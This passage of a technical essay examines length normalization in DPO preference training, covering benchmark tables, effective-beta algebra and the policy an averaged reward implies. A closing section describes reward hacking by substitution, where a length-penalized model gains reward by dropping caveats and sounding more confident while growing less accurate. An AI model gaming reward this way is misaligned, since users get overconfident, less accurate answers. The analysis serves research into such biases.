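| Base, length-biased data | Length-normalized DPO | 21.0 | 17.7 | 15.2 |
| Instruct, similar lengths | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| Instruct, similar lengths | Length-normalized DPO | 21.7 | 20.9 | 15.6 |

Normalization brought DPO almost level with SimPO in the first setting but lowered DPO's score by five points in the second. Meng and colleagues infer that normalization helps when the data favour long answers. The two settings also differ in the starting model and the source of the responses, and the appendix doesn't report the beta or answer lengths for the normalized runs.

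Huang and colleagues found a similar drop in performance in 2026. Their method weights each token by the model's attention to it when judging the two responses. They then removed the multiplication by response length, which turns the weighted sum into a weighted average. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score on MT-Bench fell from 7.19 to 6.79, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 60.8% to 62.0%, while the raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7%. This pattern would be consistent with shorter answers, since Arena-Hard has no correction for length. The result concerns attention-weighted tokens and may not carry over to plain DPO. But the training data again came from the model itself, with rejected responses slightly longer than chosen ones, so the result agrees with Meng and colleagues'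 second setting.

Developers have nonetheless adopted the average. The Tülu 3 team chose it in 2024 after finding that it worked better than the original loss, and *Limite 1B* used it in 2026. In Tülu 3's preference data, the chosen responses are on average less than three tokens longer than the rejected ones, out of more than 440. This seems to count against the view that averaging helps only with length-biased data, but individual pairs can still differ greatly in length, and averaging changes more than the treatment of length.

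Averaging also leaves the model with a reason to learn from length differences. In the simple model of stopping, a chosen response of $T$ tokens pushes on the stopping logit by $1 - hT$ in ordinary DPO, where $h$ is the policy's chance of stopping at each token. Dividing by $T$ gives $1/T - h$. For a whole pair, the $h$ cancels:

$$\text{push towards stopping} = \frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}$$

This is negative whenever the chosen response is longer, so a length-normalized loss still trains the policy to continue. With a 300-token chosen response, a 100-token rejected response and $h = 0.01$, the push is −2 in ordinary DPO, −1.33 in DPO-SANorm and an average of −0.67 in SamPO. That would explain why answers still grow under both corrected losses, and how a length gap could have affected Olmo 3 even if its developers used an average. The simple model predicts more growth under DPO-SANorm than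 under SamPO, but Tulu2's answers grew more under SamPO.

### Dividing by length also changes beta

A length-normalized reward is the ordinary implicit reward with a different beta for each response:

$$\frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta_{\text{eff}}(T)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}}(T) = \frac{\beta}{T}$$

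*Limite 1B* sets $\beta = 5$, compared with the usual 0.1. After dividing by length, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.05 on a 100-token response and 0.01 on a 500-token response. To raise the reward by 1, the summed log-ratio has to rise by 20 for the short response and by 100 for the long one. If a pair contains both responses, the loss applies a different effective $\beta$ to each.

Averaging over tokens instead of summing also lowers the effective beta, so a comparison between the two is hard to interpret. Dividing by length while keeping $\beta = 0.1$ gives an effective value of 0.001 on a 100-token response. A smaller beta lets the policy drift further from the reference model and, in ordinary DPO, tends to lengthen its answers. If the model then behaves differently, the cause could be the division by length or the hundredfold drop in beta.

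Huang and colleagues raised beta from 0.005 to 2.0 to offset the division by length. Their chosen responses average 357 tokens, and 2.0 divided by 357 is 0.0056, so the typical response kept almost the same effective beta. In the same run, a 50-token response had an effective beta of 0.04, and a 1,000-token response had 0.002. DPO-SANorm makes a similar correction by multiplying back by the mean length of each pair. Matching the typical value removes most, but not all, of the confound, because any division by length treats short and long responses differently. Giving ordinary DPO a separate beta for each pair, based on the pair's mean length, could test whether the scale alone produces the benefit.

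### Is the sum a mistake?

The sum follows from the RLHF objective, so it is not an error in DPO's derivation. Huang and colleagues suggest that length normalization hurt their model because it departs from that objective. In their view, dividing by length makes training maximise the average reward per token at the expense of the total reward.

One can work out which policy an average aims for. Suppose the normalized implicit reward matches the true reward $r$ up to a constant for each prompt, as Bradley-Terry comparisons require. Rearranging gives

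$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T\,\big(r(x, y) + C(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $C(x)$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The length that the division removed from the reward has reappeared in the policy. Take two equally good answers with $r + C = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$. The policy makes a 100-token answer about 7 times as likely as the reference model does, and a 500-token answer about 22,000 times as likely. In ordinary DPO, equal rewards bring equal multipliers at any length. An average therefore amplifies long answers that are better than a certain threshold and suppresses long answers that are worse. This is algebra about a perfect fit and not a published result, and real training stops well before that point. It does show that averaging swaps one dependence on length for another.

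Meng and colleagues argue that the reward in training should match the quantity that guides a model's generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-likelihood. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and ranks them, often uses that average, and so do multiple-choice tests. DPO's reward frequently ranks the two responses in a pair differently than the average does. In a 2024 essay, Sadhika Malladi also argues that the average is the better target.

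The argument from generation is strongest for systems that rank whole texts. A chatbot normally samples one token at a time, without computing an average over the response, and Meng and colleagues also used sampling to generate their AlpacaEval answers. Their other argument, that a raw sum of log-probabilities puts long responses at a disadvantage, applies to a loss without a reference model.

A developer may still prefer the average. With a sum, pairs of long responses tend to reach a large margin and lose influence on training sooner than pairs of short ones, and averaging puts them on the same scale. This is an argument for choosing a different objective, so it needs support from results, and the results so far vary with the model and the data.

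### Shorter answers and other biases

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that shorter answers at a similar win rate don't show that a correction has removed the bias. Length, confident tone and agreement with the user are correlated with one another and with quality. If training can no longer increase reward through length, it may do so through confident tone or agreement instead.

To rule this out, researchers would have to assess the true quality of the trained policy's own answers and check them for unwanted features other than the one they targeted. The paper surveys 30 published works on reducing such biases and finds that none reports enough to establish that its correction worked. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, including R-DPO, where it fell on summaries. Twelve report better quality but not the other measurements. The remaining thirteen, including SimPO and SamPO,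 do not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 checked how confident the policy's answers had become.

Better scores on a fixed set of responses can't show how a policy will turn out after optimisation. The paper proves this by constructing four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the reference model. Every score on the test data is identical across the four cases, even one that uses the true reward. Yet after optimisation, one policy has improved without a new bias, one has improved but picked up another bias, one has replaced the old bias with a new one, and one has become worse.

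An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows the trade-off in practice. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, with a separate reward model and a penalty on every token. Each condition had four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
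| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so an evaluation that relied on MMLU would have missed the decline. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy did not change during training, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. One likely mechanism is that caveats add tokens and reward models tend to score them lower, so removing them both reduces the penalty and raises the reward.

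The experiment used an explicit reward model, not DPO's implicit reward, and its penalty is closer to R-DPO's than to SamPO or an average. A DPO-trained model might not make the same trade. But the published tests of length corrections for DPO mostly report answer length, win rates and benchmark accuracy, and a model that had dropped its caveats could do well on all three. The effects can also be uneven. On Tulu2, SimPO scored higher than DPO on following checkable instructions (47.2 versus 43.2) but lower on grade-school maths problems (29.6 versus 43.4).
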